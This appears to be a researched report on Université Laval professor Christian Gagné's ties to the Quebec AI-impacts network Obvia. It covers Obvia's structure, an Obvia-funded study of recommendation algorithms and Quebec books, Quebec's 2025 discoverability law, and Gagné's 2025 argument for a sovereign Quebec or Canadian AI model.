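# Christian Gagné's work with Obvia on the societal impacts of AI

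## What Obvia is and what position Gagné holds in it

Obvia, the Observatoire international sur les impacts sociétaux de l'IA et du numérique, is a Quebec research network that studies how artificial intelligence and digital technology affect society. Christian Gagné, a professor of machine learning at Université Laval in Quebec City, is one of its roughly 240 research members and holds no known office in the network. He took part in one Obvia-funded project, on recommendation algorithms and Quebec books, and has given public advice on AI policy.

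### How Obvia works and who pays for it

The Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), the province's research funder, prompted the creation of Obvia in 2019. However, Obvia's *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), the latest of its annual status reports, gives the founding year as 2018. Obvia says it was created to encourage research across disciplines on the effects of AI, to support the development of AI in Quebec, and to make Quebec research better known abroad. Université Laval leads the network, which brings together twelve universities and university-level schools and eleven colleges.

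In 2023 the FRQ renewed Obvia's mandate for five years. ULaval nouvelles, the university's news service, put the new grant at $15 million for 2023–2028. Lyse Langlois, then director general, said the money would support new interdisciplinary teams, emerging projects and early-career researchers. Some of it would also go to knowledge transfer, digital literacy and public debate about AI.

Obvia is an association with no legal personality, according to its *Règles de régie interne*, the internal rules that its steering committee approved in November 2024. Université Laval manages the grant, houses the coordination center and accounts to the funder for the spending. If the grant ends, the association must stop using the name Obvia unless the university agrees otherwise in writing. The director general, the seven scientific directors and the heads of the research groups all serve without pay.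 Obvia is therefore closer to a shared grant with a program attached than to an institute with its own scientists, and most of its members have their main job elsewhere.

A steering committee governs Obvia. It has an independent chair and eleven voting delegates from Laval, the other universities, the colleges and outside partners. It approves budgets and appoints everyone who runs a part of the network. A separate scientific committee sets the research strategy, decides on funding programs and admits new members.

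For researchers outside those committees, the calls for projects probably matter most. Obvia runs two programs. The "innovative projects" program funds new interdisciplinary teams, and the "thematic interventions" program draws on expertise already in the network to inform decisions on emerging issues. The sums are modest by the standards of AI research. In the fifth round of innovative projects, Obvia gave seven teams a total of $837,000, or about $120,000 each. Gagné's one Obvia grant came from the first stream of the innovative-projects call.

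### The seven axes

Obvia divides its work among seven thematic research groups, which it calls axes in French and sometimes "hubs" in English. Two co-heads run each axis for a renewable three-year term and set its program with the researchers attached to it. The steering committee appoints the co-heads after a call for candidates.

The table gives the subject of each axis, based on the conclusion of the 2026 status report, and the people responsible for its chapter in that edition and in Obvia's *Status Report on the Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology* (2025). Some axes have three names for two posts, perhaps because one is an assistant's. The acknowledgments in the 2025 edition thank "the co-heads and their assistants".

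| Axis | What it works on | Responsible in 2025 | Responsible in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics, governance and democracy | The promise of more autonomous AI systems against their risks, and how to govern them in advance | Allison Marchildon, Bryn Williams-Jones, Aliya Affdal | Aliya Affdal, Hazar Haidar, Emmanuelle Marceau |
| Sustainable health | What AI does to care: precision and efficiency, but also trust, bias and responsibility | Marie-Pierre Gagnon, Martin Cousineau | Martin Cousineau, Émilie Dionne, Marie-Pierre Gagnon |
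| Industry 4.0, work and employment | Management by algorithm, and its effects on skills, job quality and power at work | Julie M.E Garneau, Christian Lévesque | Charles Antoine Rioux, Julie M.E Garneau, Christian Lévesque |
| Arts, media and cultural diversity | Transparency, fair pay for creators, digital sovereignty and media hype about AI | Véronique Guèvremont, Colette Brin | Véronique Guèvremont, Colette Brin |
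| Education and empowerment | Personalized learning, the changing role of teachers, and equity | Nadia Naffi, Valéry Psyché | Valéry Psyché, Ann-Louise Davidson |
| Digital sobriety and socio-ecological transition | Whether digital tools actually help an ecological transition | Christophe Abrassart, Stéphane Roche | Christophe Abrassart, Stéphane Roche |
| Law, cyberjustice and cybersecurity | Patchy regulation, and the lack of agreement on how to audit AI | Vincent Gautrais, Anne-Sophie Hulin, Sébastien Gambs | Vincent Gautrais, Sébastien Gambs, Alexandre Désy |

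Gagné is not listed in either column. The name most relevant to his work with Obvia is Véronique Guèvremont, who co-heads the arts axis and led the book project on which he was a co-applicant.

### Gagné and the institute he directs

Gagné earned a degree in computer engineering from Université Laval in 2000 and a doctorate in electrical engineering there in 2005. His thesis was on evolutionary algorithms, which search for good solutions by varying and selecting among many candidates, and he applied them to pattern recognition and optical design. After postdoctoral work in France and Switzerland and about two years in industry, he returned to Laval as a professor in 2008. His website lists deep learning and stochastic optimization as his main interests. He works on how well neural networks perform on altered or unfamiliar data, and on making them easier to interpret. Much of this work has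 uses in microscopy, health, transportation and energy.

Since 2019 he has held a Canada-CIFAR AI Chair, a research chair funded by the Canadian research organization CIFAR. The current term runs to 2030 and provides $500,000. He is also an associate academic member of Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal.

He is the founding director of Université Laval's Institute Intelligence and Data (IID), which he has led since 2019, the year Obvia gives for its own founding. The IID and Obvia are separate bodies, though both are based at Laval and the IID has an ethics theme of its own. Unlike Obvia, the IID belongs to a single university, and much of its work is developing AI methods. The Institute Intelligence and Data's *Christian Gagné* page lists four research thrusts: the physical environment, health and life sciences, methods of AI and data processing, and "Ethics, Confidentiality and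 Social Acceptability". Gagné is listed under methods. The same page lists Obvia as one of six research groups to which he belongs, along with centers for robotics and vision, big data and sustainable health.

Obvia lists Université Laval as a member institution, but not the IID. Gagné's work as head of the IID is therefore not part of Obvia's work, even when it concerns the ethics of AI.

### What a "chercheur membre" is

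In the CV he updated on 3 January 2026, Gagné describes himself as a "chercheur membre" (member researcher) of Obvia. It is the last of eight memberships on the first page. He doesn't give a membership category, axis or admission date. He lists one grant from Obvia, among about thirty he has held as co-applicant.

Gagné's CV is good evidence that he has held no office in Obvia, because it lists none there and is thorough about his offices elsewhere. It includes his seat on the management board of Laval's big data research center, his place on the university's AI advisory committee since 2023, and even his three years as secretary of his department's assembly. If he had served as co-head of an Obvia axis, he would very likely have listed that too.

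His membership category is less clear. Obvia's 2024 rules list four kinds of member: regular, associate, college and collaborating. Its *Become a member* page adds a fifth, for students, and lists eight research themes instead of seven. Gagné is presumably a regular or associate member, since both categories require a doctorate and a post at a college or university, which he has. A regular member contributes "significantly" to Obvia's work through research and publications and intends to take an active part in its scientific life, including committees and juries. Obvia expects less of associate members in both respects.

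Obvia's online member profiles show each member's category and thematic groups, which is usually enough to establish their position. No such profile of Gagné is known, though one may exist. His project with Guèvremont, who heads the arts axis, suggests that he may belong to that axis, but one project is not enough to establish membership, and his applied work would fit the health axis about as well.

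To join, a candidate finds a regular member to act as sponsor and submits a two-page CV with a statement of how they plan to take part. The scientific committee then decides. Membership lasts up to two years, and the committee renews it if the member is still interested and still meets the conditions. Members should "as far as possible" publish and apply for grants with other members, acknowledge Obvia's support where they have had it, and attend its seminars, conferences and committees. Some members may do a lot of this and others very little, so membership alone shows that the committee thought Gagné's work relevant to Obvia, but not that he helped with any particular study or agrees with any particular recommendation.

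One of Obvia's rules may keep Gagné out of its scientific leadership. The scientific committee, on which the axis co-heads sit, is open only to members whose main activity is not research aimed at developing AI or digital technology. Gagné's main field is new machine learning methods, so the rule seems to exclude him, though this is an inference from its wording and there is no known ruling on his case. The rule does not affect ordinary membership, and Obvia's community includes scientists and engineers alongside people from health, the humanities and the social sciences. This suggests that Obvia wants technical researchers in the network while leaving its scientific direction mostly to others.

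### The status reports and the 2024 dialogue

Obvia's annual status reports are the closest it has to a collective statement. Each axis writes a chapter on recent research, open debates and unanswered questions in its field. The second edition came out in May 2025, when generative AI was spreading through workplaces. In its announcement, Obvia (2025) stressed that the technology was advancing faster than the law, and called education and training essential for the whole population.

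The third edition, from 2026, focuses more on "agentic" AI, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Obvia mainly warns that this growing autonomy raises the risk that people will lose control over decisions and that power will collect in a few private companies, while governments and civil society are losing their ability to steer the technology. Obvia calls for governance that acts before harm occurs, with human supervision, transparency, audits and traceability throughout a system's life, and for workers, professionals and citizens to take part in the decisions.

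This is Obvia's position, not necessarily Gagné's. The credits of the 2026 edition list forty people, including the heads of the chapters, their collaborators and the coordinator, but not Gagné. He isn't in the credits of the 2025 edition either, so there is no basis for naming him as a contributor to either report. His absence is not very significant, because even if all forty were members of Obvia, some two hundred other members would be missing too, and a chapter may cite a researcher who didn't help write it.

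Obvia's *Dialogues interdisciplinaires* (2024), a smaller publication on the major risks of generative AI, makes the same point more clearly because its contributors sign what they write. It grew out of a panel held in Montreal in August 2023 at the request of Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who was then scientific director of Mila. Obvia organized the series with Mila and IVADO, an AI research consortium that the Université de Montréal leads and that includes Laval as a partner. After the panel, six people answered written questions: Bengio, the jurist Caroline Lequesne, the political scientist Hugo Loiseau, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, the technology writer and entrepreneur Juliette Powell, and the communication researcher Sonja Solomun.

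They disagreed. Bengio described three dangers: deliberate misuse, excessive concentration of power, and loss of control over very capable systems. Lequesne accepted that the worst scenarios deserve attention but warned against neglecting present problems for hypothetical future ones, since AI already helps to manipulate opinion and produce pornographic deepfakes. Solomun focused more on the few companies whose decisions affect billions of people. A document with Obvia's name on the cover therefore does not necessarily present a single Obvia view, or one that its members share.

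Gagné was not on the panel and is not among the publication's six contributors or three scientific directors. He had ties to all three organizing bodies, as a member of Obvia, an associate of Mila and a grant holder at IVADO. At about the time the dialogue appeared, he had $80,000 from IVADO for 2024–2026 for a technical project on generative models, under a research theme called "safe and aligned AI".

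## The Obvia project on recommendation algorithms and Quebec books

Online bookstores use recommendation algorithms, software that chooses and ranks the items a customer sees. It can lead readers to books they were not looking for or keep showing them the same bestsellers. The one Obvia-funded project in which Gagné took part examined the conditions under which these algorithms would help readers find Quebec literary works. The team published its conclusions in a white paper in February 2026. The paper is mostly about what the Quebec book trade would like the government to do.

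### The grant, the team and Gagné's part

Guèvremont, who led the project, is a law professor at Université Laval and holds a UNESCO chair on the diversity of cultural expressions. Obvia lists seven co-researchers: two other jurists (Vincent Gautrais and Pierre-Luc Déziel), three researchers in computing and engineering (Gagné, Audrey Durand and Richard Khoury), an information scientist (Audrey Laplante) and a literary scholar (René Audet). Durand did her doctorate under Gagné on "bandits", methods often used in recommendation systems, by which a program learns through trial and error which option gives the best results.

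Obvia gave the project $159,469. Gagné dates the grant 2019–2022 in his CV, and IID's *Enable AI to be of service in the diversity of cultural expressions* gives the same dates. However, the white paper, *Vers des politiques publiques aptes à favoriser la découvrabilité d’une diversité d’œuvres* (Guèvremont, Richer and colleagues, 2026), gives 2020–2024 and says that work began in January 2020. An extension might explain the difference, since the main panel did not meet until June 2023, but this is a guess.

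Guèvremont also held a larger federal grant, with Gagné again as co-applicant. The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council gave $294,172 for 2020–2023 to study how to guarantee access to Canadian cultural content online. The white paper's acknowledgments list only Obvia and the FRQ as funders, so there is no reason to assume the federal grant funded it.

Gagné was a co-researcher on the Obvia grant and sat on the white paper's scientific committee. He is not one of the white paper's seven listed authors, who are Guèvremont, Iris Richer, Joanie Grenier, Audet, Déziel, Octavio Kulesz and Laplante. None of the three computing researchers is an author. The committee's eight members are the same eight researchers who were on the original project, so his seat may mean little more than that he was on the team from the start.

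No known source describes a technical contribution by Gagné to the project. He was qualified to make one, having held two federal grants on personalized recommendation in 2016, one with the photography site 500px and one with the search company Coveo, each worth just under $25,000 for six months. But the white paper reports no algorithm that the team built, trained or tested. He may have explained how recommendation systems work, or commented on the questionnaires or drafts. Guèvremont and colleagues thank the committee for its involvement and expertise without saying who did what.

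### How a book gets lost online

The white paper's central term is discoverability. Guèvremont and colleagues take their definition from a joint mission of the Quebec and French culture ministries: a work is discoverable if it is available online and people can spot it among many others, including people who were not looking for it. They divide this into four aspects:

- Availability: the work is on the platform at all, which is the minimum.
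- Visibility: the platform displays the work in a way that attracts attention.
- Effective access: the reader has the equipment, money, skills and knowledge needed to get it.
- Recommendation: someone or something suggests the work to the reader, and this may or may not be an algorithm.

A book can be available without being very visible, and a reader can find and buy a book without having effective access to it. People in the trade told the team that a Quebec title is fairly easy to find on the big sales platforms if you already know it, but hard to come across if you don't. Librarians described readers who bought an e-book from Amazon and then couldn't open it on a Kobo device, because Amazon sells e-books in its own Kindle format.

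Recommendation algorithms work in two main ways, and most systems combine them. One is to find customers with a similar history of purchases or loans and suggest what they chose. The other is to compare books using their full text, reviews gathered from the web, or metadata (descriptive information such as title, author, genre, summary and subject codes). Stores generally tune these systems to produce sales, which favors titles that already sell well. A new novel from a small Quebec press has few buyers, so comparing customers does little to get it recommended. It depends more on comparisons between books, and therefore on its metadata.

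That metadata is often poor. Guèvremont and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which nearly 14% of distributed titles had no cover image, summary, biography or other enriching information. Publishers copy the same basic data by hand into several systems, which wastes time and introduces errors. Quebec publishers may change a title or summary as late as two weeks before publication, while data for European books can arrive six to eight weeks before their Quebec release because they come out in Europe first. The Quebec industry also underuses the international subject codes Thema and BISAC, so a search for novels about the Second World War may miss a Quebec novel on that subject.

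This example, which uses invented numbers and is not the project's method, shows how ranking and metadata interact. Suppose a store scores each book by how likely a certain customer is to want it, and shows the highest score first. A foreign bestseller gets 0.80 and a Quebec novel gets 0.76, so the bestseller comes first. If the store then adds a bonus of 0.05 to every Quebec book, the novel rises to 0.81 and moves ahead. But the software can add the bonus only if the metadata identify the novel as a Quebec book. If that field is empty, the novel stays at 0.76, behind the bestseller.

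The size of the bonus matters too. With a bonus of 0.03, the novel would reach only 0.79 and stay second, while with a very large bonus, the algorithm would recommend books to readers who don't want them.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a Quebec book. Participants in the study wondered about authors who had moved abroad, foreign authors writing about Quebec, and translations. They leaned toward using the place of publication because it is simple to check. That rule would give the bonus to a Quebec publisher's translation of a foreign thriller but not to a Montreal novelist's book published in Paris. One publisher told the team that their house avoids the label "Quebec literature" because it believes that "francophone" or even "French" literature makes its books more visible. Books labelled that way would miss the bonus in the example.

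### How the team consulted the book trade

The team spent 2020 and the first half of 2021 on background research and then consulted the book trade in two phases. For the first, in 2021–2022, it recruited 30 people through professional associations and its advisory committee: seven booksellers, six librarians, five authors, five publishers, four distributors and three developers of digital platforms or tools. They answered a 38-question online survey, and 21 of them joined two online workshops in June 2022. The team wanted to collect as wide a range of concerns as possible, so it kept even those that only one person raised.

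The second phase (2023–2025) used a modified Delphi process. The Delphi method tests whether a group of experts can agree. The experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the group answered, and then answer again, keeping or changing their positions. Anonymity makes it harder for a powerful or persuasive member to sway the rest.

In June 2023, 17 people completed three rounds of a Delphi process in a single day in Quebec City, though the process usually takes weeks or months. Many first-phase participants were unavailable, so the team recruited again. The new panel had four authors, three publishers, three booksellers, three librarians, three developers and one distributor. They rated proposals on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The team had decided beforehand that a proposal would pass if at least 13 of the 17 agreed or strongly agreed, unless two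 people strongly disagreed. The next day, the panel discussed the results openly for half a day.

Two features of this design could have affected the answers. The researchers based the proposals on concerns from the first phase, but they chose which needs and tools to put to the panel. Participants also heard talks about AI in the cultural industries between rounds, while the researchers analyzed the results. Someone who changed an answer may have been responding to a talk rather than to the other panelists. Guèvremont and colleagues do not name the speakers.

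### What the trade feared and what it agreed on

In the first phase, more than half of respondents were concerned or strongly concerned about the lack of variety in algorithmic recommendations. They thought the systems favored bestsellers and new releases over older titles, and kept suggesting the same things. Some found the suggestions bad. A "you may also like" list often contained other books by the same author, and when a publisher reissued a book under a new identifying number, the software could recommend the new edition to people who had read the old one.

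They also complained that they couldn't see how the systems worked. A platform can change its algorithm without notice and undo months of a small publisher's promotion. More than a third of respondents found recommendation tools rather inaccessible for their own use, mostly because they lacked money, skills or usable data. Nearly half were strongly concerned about readers' privacy, and some feared that algorithms would replace the advice of booksellers and librarians.

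Some participants praised the recommendations of Amazon, Kobo and Leslibraires.ca, the shared site of Quebec's independent bookstores. A few thought a well-designed algorithm would automatically favor Quebec books for readers who already buy them. That is plausible, but it would do little for readers who have never tried one. Others wanted platforms to openly adopt a bias toward Quebec or Indigenous literature.

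In the second phase, the panel agreed on 28 measures and failed to agree on 11. The white paper doesn't give vote counts for individual measures, but the threshold for agreement means that each agreed measure had at least 13 supporters out of 17 and no more than one strong opponent. The table lists the measures most important to the project's original question, with any further indication of support.

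| Measure | Support | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Legislate on sales platforms' recommendation algorithms, to favor a diversity of Quebec works | At least 13 of 17 | The panel could not settle on the means and wanted more consultation |
| Legislate to make these algorithms transparent and explainable | At least 13 of 17, with "broad" agreement | The method is again open |
| Revise Quebec's 1981 book law for the digital market | At least 13 of 17, with "broad" agreement | The current law requires institutions to buy from accredited bookstores |
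| Add metadata for Quebec publishers, authors and subjects | At least 13 of 17 | Authors could also choose to identify themselves as members of a minority or Indigenous nation |
| Make platforms cooperate with the Quebec trade on metadata | At least 13 of 17 | Participants thought the obstacles were more operational than legal |
| Show a "Quebec works" category on the home pages of sales platforms | At least 13 of 17 | For library platforms the panel preferred a symbol, such as a fleur-de-lis, on the cover |
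| Promote Quebec book platforms to the public | At least 13 of 17 | The panel chose this as the priority among four measures on platforms |

The panel was much less sure what to do about the algorithms themselves. The team offered four priorities: pay Quebec bookstores and platforms to develop algorithms, train the book trade to use them, have local companies share systems and resources, or invest in human recommendation. None reached the threshold, but participants ranked sharing systems and resources first or second more often than any other option.

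These four options include the ones closest to Gagné's expertise. The project therefore produced agreement that the government should regulate recommendation algorithms, but no agreed plan for building them. Its original question was what conditions would make the algorithms useful. The metadata measures come closest to answering it, because an algorithm must be able to identify Quebec books before it can favor them.

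Some technical work on this problem already exists outside the project. Christian Roy, who sat on the project's advisory committee, and two others in the Quebec book world initiated TAMIS, a tool that uses AI to extract themes, people and places from a book's full text as extra metadata. A version has run on Leslibraires.ca since May 2023, with about fifty publishers participating. Participants liked it but wanted a person to check the keywords. Guèvremont and colleagues think it is too early to judge its effect.

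### How much the agreement proves

The panel can show which measures the book trade would support, which is useful to a government that needs its cooperation. But agreement within the trade does not show that a measure works, and the team did not change a ranking and count how many more Quebec books readers then saw, bought or read. Most of the participants sell, publish, write or lend books, and there was no category for readers. Several of the measures would also bring these participants subsidies or free promotion.

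Guèvremont and colleagues also acknowledge that although nearly all researchers say local works are hard to find on the big international platforms, few statistics support this. They found almost no research on how discoverable Quebec books are online. Without a baseline, it would be hard to tell whether a law had improved discoverability.

Algorithms may also matter less for books than for other media. In a 2023 survey by Quebec's statistics institute, only 25% of readers used the internet to discover books, while 61% of listeners used it to discover music. Fewer than half of those readers used online stores, which suggests that only about 12% of all readers discover books through the sites whose rankings the panel most wanted to regulate. The case for acting now rests mainly on the expectation that this share will grow. More than half of readers aged 15 to 29 mostly read authors from outside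 Quebec, which gives some reason for concern, although the figure does not show that algorithms are the cause.

The panel was small, and unusual in that its members were interested in the subject and knew more about digital tools than most people in the book trade. The researchers had hoped to cover Indigenous and minority literatures properly but did not manage to recruit a panel that represented those groups. They recommend separate studies designed with them.

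The biggest gap is generative AI. The study excludes its effects on writing and production, and data collection ended in the summer of 2023, when few people in the trade were using it. Guèvremont and colleagues defend the exclusion because generative AI has so far mostly affected the creation of books, while they studied distribution and access. This defense is only partly convincing, because they also note that machine-written books add to the mass of titles in which a Quebec novel can disappear, and they expect that chatbots could become one of the main ways people get cultural recommendations.

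If that happens, the project's measures will fit the problem less well. A reader who asks a chatbot for a good novel may never see a store's ranked list, so a bonus in that list would not help. Better metadata might still help if the chatbot searches the web or a catalog. Whether a model knows Quebec literature at all is a separate question, closer to Gagné's later argument for models suited to Quebec French. Obvia returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Enjeux de l’intelligence artificielle pour les milieux de la culture* (Guèvremont and Brin, 2026), a report on AI in Quebec's cultural and news sectors.

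### Quebec's 2025 discoverability law

Quebec passed a law on discoverability before the white paper appeared. A government advisory committee had recommended one in 2024. Newswire.ca's *Découvrabilité des contenus culturels québécois francophones* lists Guèvremont among the signatories of the committee's report; Gagné was not on the committee. After a public consultation, the government introduced a bill in May 2025, and the legislature adopted it on December 11. The Delphi panel met before the committee reported, so the panel's results could have reached the government through Guèvremont, but there is no known evidence that they shaped the law.

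The law adds to Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms a right to the discoverability of, and access to, cultural content originally in French, within limits the law sets. It applies directly to platforms that offer video, music or "other audio content", and to those that give access to such services. The government can extend it by regulation to platforms for other kinds of online cultural content.

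So the law does not automatically cover books in general. Audiobooks are a likely exception, since they seem to count as other audio content. Covering them could be useful, because participants said the big audiobook platforms had poor filters for Quebec titles. E-books would need a regulation to be covered. Coverage of printed books sold online is even less certain, because the law refers to services that give access to cultural content online, and a printed book arrives by mail. The publishers' association ANEL (2024) had asked for a law that covered every cultural sector, including books, even though Quebec already regulates the book trade.

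Even if the government extended the law to bookstores, it would protect works originally in French, whereas the project was about Quebec works, including those in English and Indigenous languages. One of the book trade's main complaints was that books from France crowd out local ones. Suppose the foreign bestseller in the earlier example is a novel from Paris, and every book originally written in French gets the 0.05 bonus. The bestseller then scores 0.85 and the Quebec novel 0.81, so their order doesn't change. An English-language novel from Montreal would get no bonus.

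Much of the law's effect depends on regulations that the government may make but is not required to. These can define French-language content, set the quantity or proportion that platforms must offer, and impose duties to recommend, highlight or display it, with different rules for different kinds of content. In February 2026, two months after the law passed, Guèvremont and colleagues still described rules on recommendation algorithms as something it could lead to.

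## Gagné's public advice on AI policy

Gagné's best-documented policy position is his 2025 argument for a national AI, meaning models that Canada or Quebec would develop and control, and that would suit their languages and culture. He also took part in a provincial consultation on AI rules in 2023, but what he said there is unknown.

### The 2023 consultation and other advisory work

In April 2023 the Quebec government asked its innovation council, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, to lead a public reflection on how to regulate AI. The council brought together nearly 250 experts on six themes, collected more than 420 answers to a public questionnaire and held a forum for about 1,500 people, according to its final report, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy's *Prêt pour l'IA* (2024).

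Gagné contributed to the first theme, governance. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre de gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle* lists him, as director of the IID, among 24 people the organizers consulted in workshops, discussion groups or interviews. The jurist Anne-Sophie Hulin and Sophie Larivière-Mantha, then president of Quebec's order of engineers, wrote the group's report. It summarizes the discussions without attributing opinions to individuals, so its advice can't be treated as Gagné's.

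Hulin and Larivière-Mantha recommended a framework law with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI and a ban on the most dangerous ones. An independent authority would carry out inspections, handle complaints and impose penalties. They also thought that generative AI and other very capable systems might need rules on the technology itself, as well as on its uses. Two of their guiding principles resemble Gagné's later argument: Quebec should try to exercise some digital sovereignty, and AI models should fit Quebec's circumstances. He may have influenced these principles or been influenced by them, but there is no evidence of either.

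Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy adopted both main recommendations in January 2024. Quebec still had no AI-specific law that March, when Obvia reviewed the council's advice in *Le Québec se positionne à l'égard de l'IA* (2024), and none is known to have followed. The province has done more about its own use of AI, for example through the ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Mesures clés 2024-2026*, a set of measures for the public administration. Hulin and Larivière-Mantha wanted Quebec's law to fit with the federal AI bill, but that bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

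Gagné sits on Université Laval's AI advisory committee and is one of eight researchers on an IVADO project to develop a framework for judging how ready health organizations are to use AI.

### The argument for a national AI

Gagné chose the title "Plaidoyer pour une IA nationale" ("A plea for a national AI") for a talk at a conference in Quebec City on November 11–12, 2025. His own institute co-organized the conference. Université Laval previewed the talk in an article based on an interview with him. His argument there has six steps:

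1. American technology companies dominate AI, and Canada and Quebec depend on them.
2. The US government could exploit this by restricting access to AI models or making them more expensive.
3. US law gives American authorities access to data that Canadians store with American companies, even on servers in Canada.
4. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France have shown that a developer can build competitive models with far fewer resources than the American giants have.
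5. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, offer a cheaper starting point, but they often suit Quebec's language and culture poorly.
6. Two Swiss universities have already built a sovereign multilingual model, Apertus, so the idea works.

Gagné concludes that it is strongly in Quebec's interest to develop new models that perform well in Quebec French. Most steps in his argument hold up at least in part, but the strongest ones support running AI on Canadian computers more than training a new Canadian model.

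### Dependence and loss of access

Gagné warned that Canada could easily become a victim of economic blackmail. This was hypothetical in November 2025, but on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

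This is good evidence that the US government can take a leading model off the market at short notice. Canadian users presumably lost access to the two Anthropic models for 19 days, though there is no known account of the effect in Canada. Canada is exempt from many US export licensing rules, but that doesn't help if the company withdraws the model for everyone. Canada was vulnerable in the way Gagné described, although users could still switch to other models and nothing suggests that the US government was trying to pressure or blackmail Canada.

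His warning about prices is weaker. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance was falling at least ninefold a year, depending on the task. A government could still impose a tax or surcharge, but it would be working against a strong trend.

The article also leaves out Cohere, a Toronto company that trains its own language models. In 2024 the federal government promised it up to $240 million for computing power. If a national AI means one that a Canadian company develops and controls, Canada arguably has one already. Cohere's models support French but are not designed specifically for Quebec.

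### What the CLOUD Act allows

The article dates the CLOUD Act to the mid-2000s, but Congress passed it in March 2018. The mistake may be the journalist's, since the date isn't in a direct quotation. The act settled a dispute that began in 2013, when Microsoft refused to give US investigators emails stored in Ireland. It requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are.

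Under the act, investigators generally need a warrant to obtain the content of emails or files, and a judge must first find probable cause to believe that the data contain evidence of a crime. For some other records, a lesser court order or a subpoena is enough. The provider can challenge the demand, but the act's own procedure for objecting that disclosure would break another country's law applies only if that country has an agreement with the United States. Canada began negotiating one in 2022, and there is no known final agreement.

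Gagné also mentioned intelligence services, but they rely mainly on a different law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress added it in 2008, which is closer to the date in the article. Section 702 lets the services collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate warrant for each person, and is probably the greater worry for a foreign government.

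Gagné therefore went too far in saying that sensitive data in an American cloud are not protected. But his concern is reasonable, because a US judge can order an American company to disclose Quebec health records without a Canadian court's approval.

A national model would not solve this by itself, because the risk depends on who controls the computers. If a Quebec hospital runs a Chinese open model on its own servers, US investigators have no American provider to order under the CLOUD Act. If it runs a Quebec-made model on Microsoft's cloud, its data are within the act's reach. Even a Canadian cloud company may fall under US jurisdiction if it does enough business in the United States. Encryption helps protect stored files, but a model usually has to process text unencrypted.

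### What DeepSeek and Mistral spent

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives a training cost of US$5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

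Mistral isn't a small operation either. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, two months before Gagné's talk.

This doesn't contradict Gagné's literal claim, which was only that a developer doesn't need to be a big American company. And because DeepSeek published many of its methods, a latecomer would not have to repeat all of its research. But both developers had far more money than a university institute. In April 2026, the Quebec government gave the IID $2 million over two years, much of it for ordinary operations, according to Université Laval (2026). DeepSeek's final training run alone would have cost about C$7.6 million, nearly four times as much.

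### Quebec French

It is plausible that open models handle Quebec French badly, since Quebec texts make up only a small part of the French available online. Gagné gave no measurements in the article, but his colleagues have begun to collect some. In *A Set of Quebec-French Corpus of Regional Expressions and Terms* (2025), David Beauchemin, Richard Khoury and colleagues built a test of 4,633 Quebec idiomatic phrases and ran it on 94 models. Khoury was also a co-researcher on the Obvia book project.

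A poor score on such a test would not mean that Quebec needs to train a model from scratch, because developers can train an existing open model further on Quebec texts. This is much cheaper and should work well for vocabulary and expressions, but it may do less to change cultural assumptions from the model's original data. Gagné seems open to this approach, since he called open models an interesting way to develop a national AI with fewer resources.

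### Apertus as a proof of concept

The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, from more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of the data was not in English. They published the training code and methods as well as the models.

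Before its final tuning, the larger Apertus model averaged 67.5% on a group of general language tests, according to its developers. Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 67.3%, and a similarly sized Qwen2.5 model from Alibaba scored 69.8%. So Apertus was roughly level with good open models from 2024, but weaker in mathematics and coding, and far behind the best commercial models of its time.

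Gagné acknowledged that Apertus was not the best model and stressed that it was only version 1.0. Apertus is convincing proof that public institutions can train a respectable model, but it provides much less evidence about whether hospitals, companies and citizens would choose such a model over a better foreign one.

Switzerland also had a much larger computer. Training the 70-billion-parameter model took about six million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. Université Laval's tamIA cluster opened in April 2025 and cost $21.6 million (Université Laval, 2025). It will have 75 servers at full capacity, according to Institut intelligence et données' *Rapport biennal 2023-2025* (2026). If each server had eight chips as fast as the Swiss ones, the same training run would take up the whole cluster for about 14 months, leaving no time for other researchers.

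A new cluster could improve these odds. Université Laval (2026) announced in September 2026 that it was building one on its campus with Mila and the Vector Institute, Toronto's AI research center, and expected it to be fully operational that fall. How much it helps a national model will depend on the cluster's size and how much computing time one project can get. Such clusters generally use American chips, as Apertus did. This is a milder form of dependence, because installed chips keep working if the US government blocks new sales.

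### What Gagné's institute is doing

The IID's own projects are closer to testing and adapting models than to building one from scratch. Part of the $2 million from April 2026 will help set up a center of expertise in generative AI, which will evaluate models and adapt them to Quebec's language and culture. Gagné called the center key to a sovereign AI rooted in that culture.

In August, Université Laval (2026) announced another $2.1 million over two years from the province for a secure, "sovereign" test bench, where public servants and academics can try out uses of AI in public services. Gagné said the partnership would help make AI more sovereign, technically and culturally. His institute therefore benefits financially from the kind of policy he recommends. This is a reason to look for independent estimates of the costs and benefits, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

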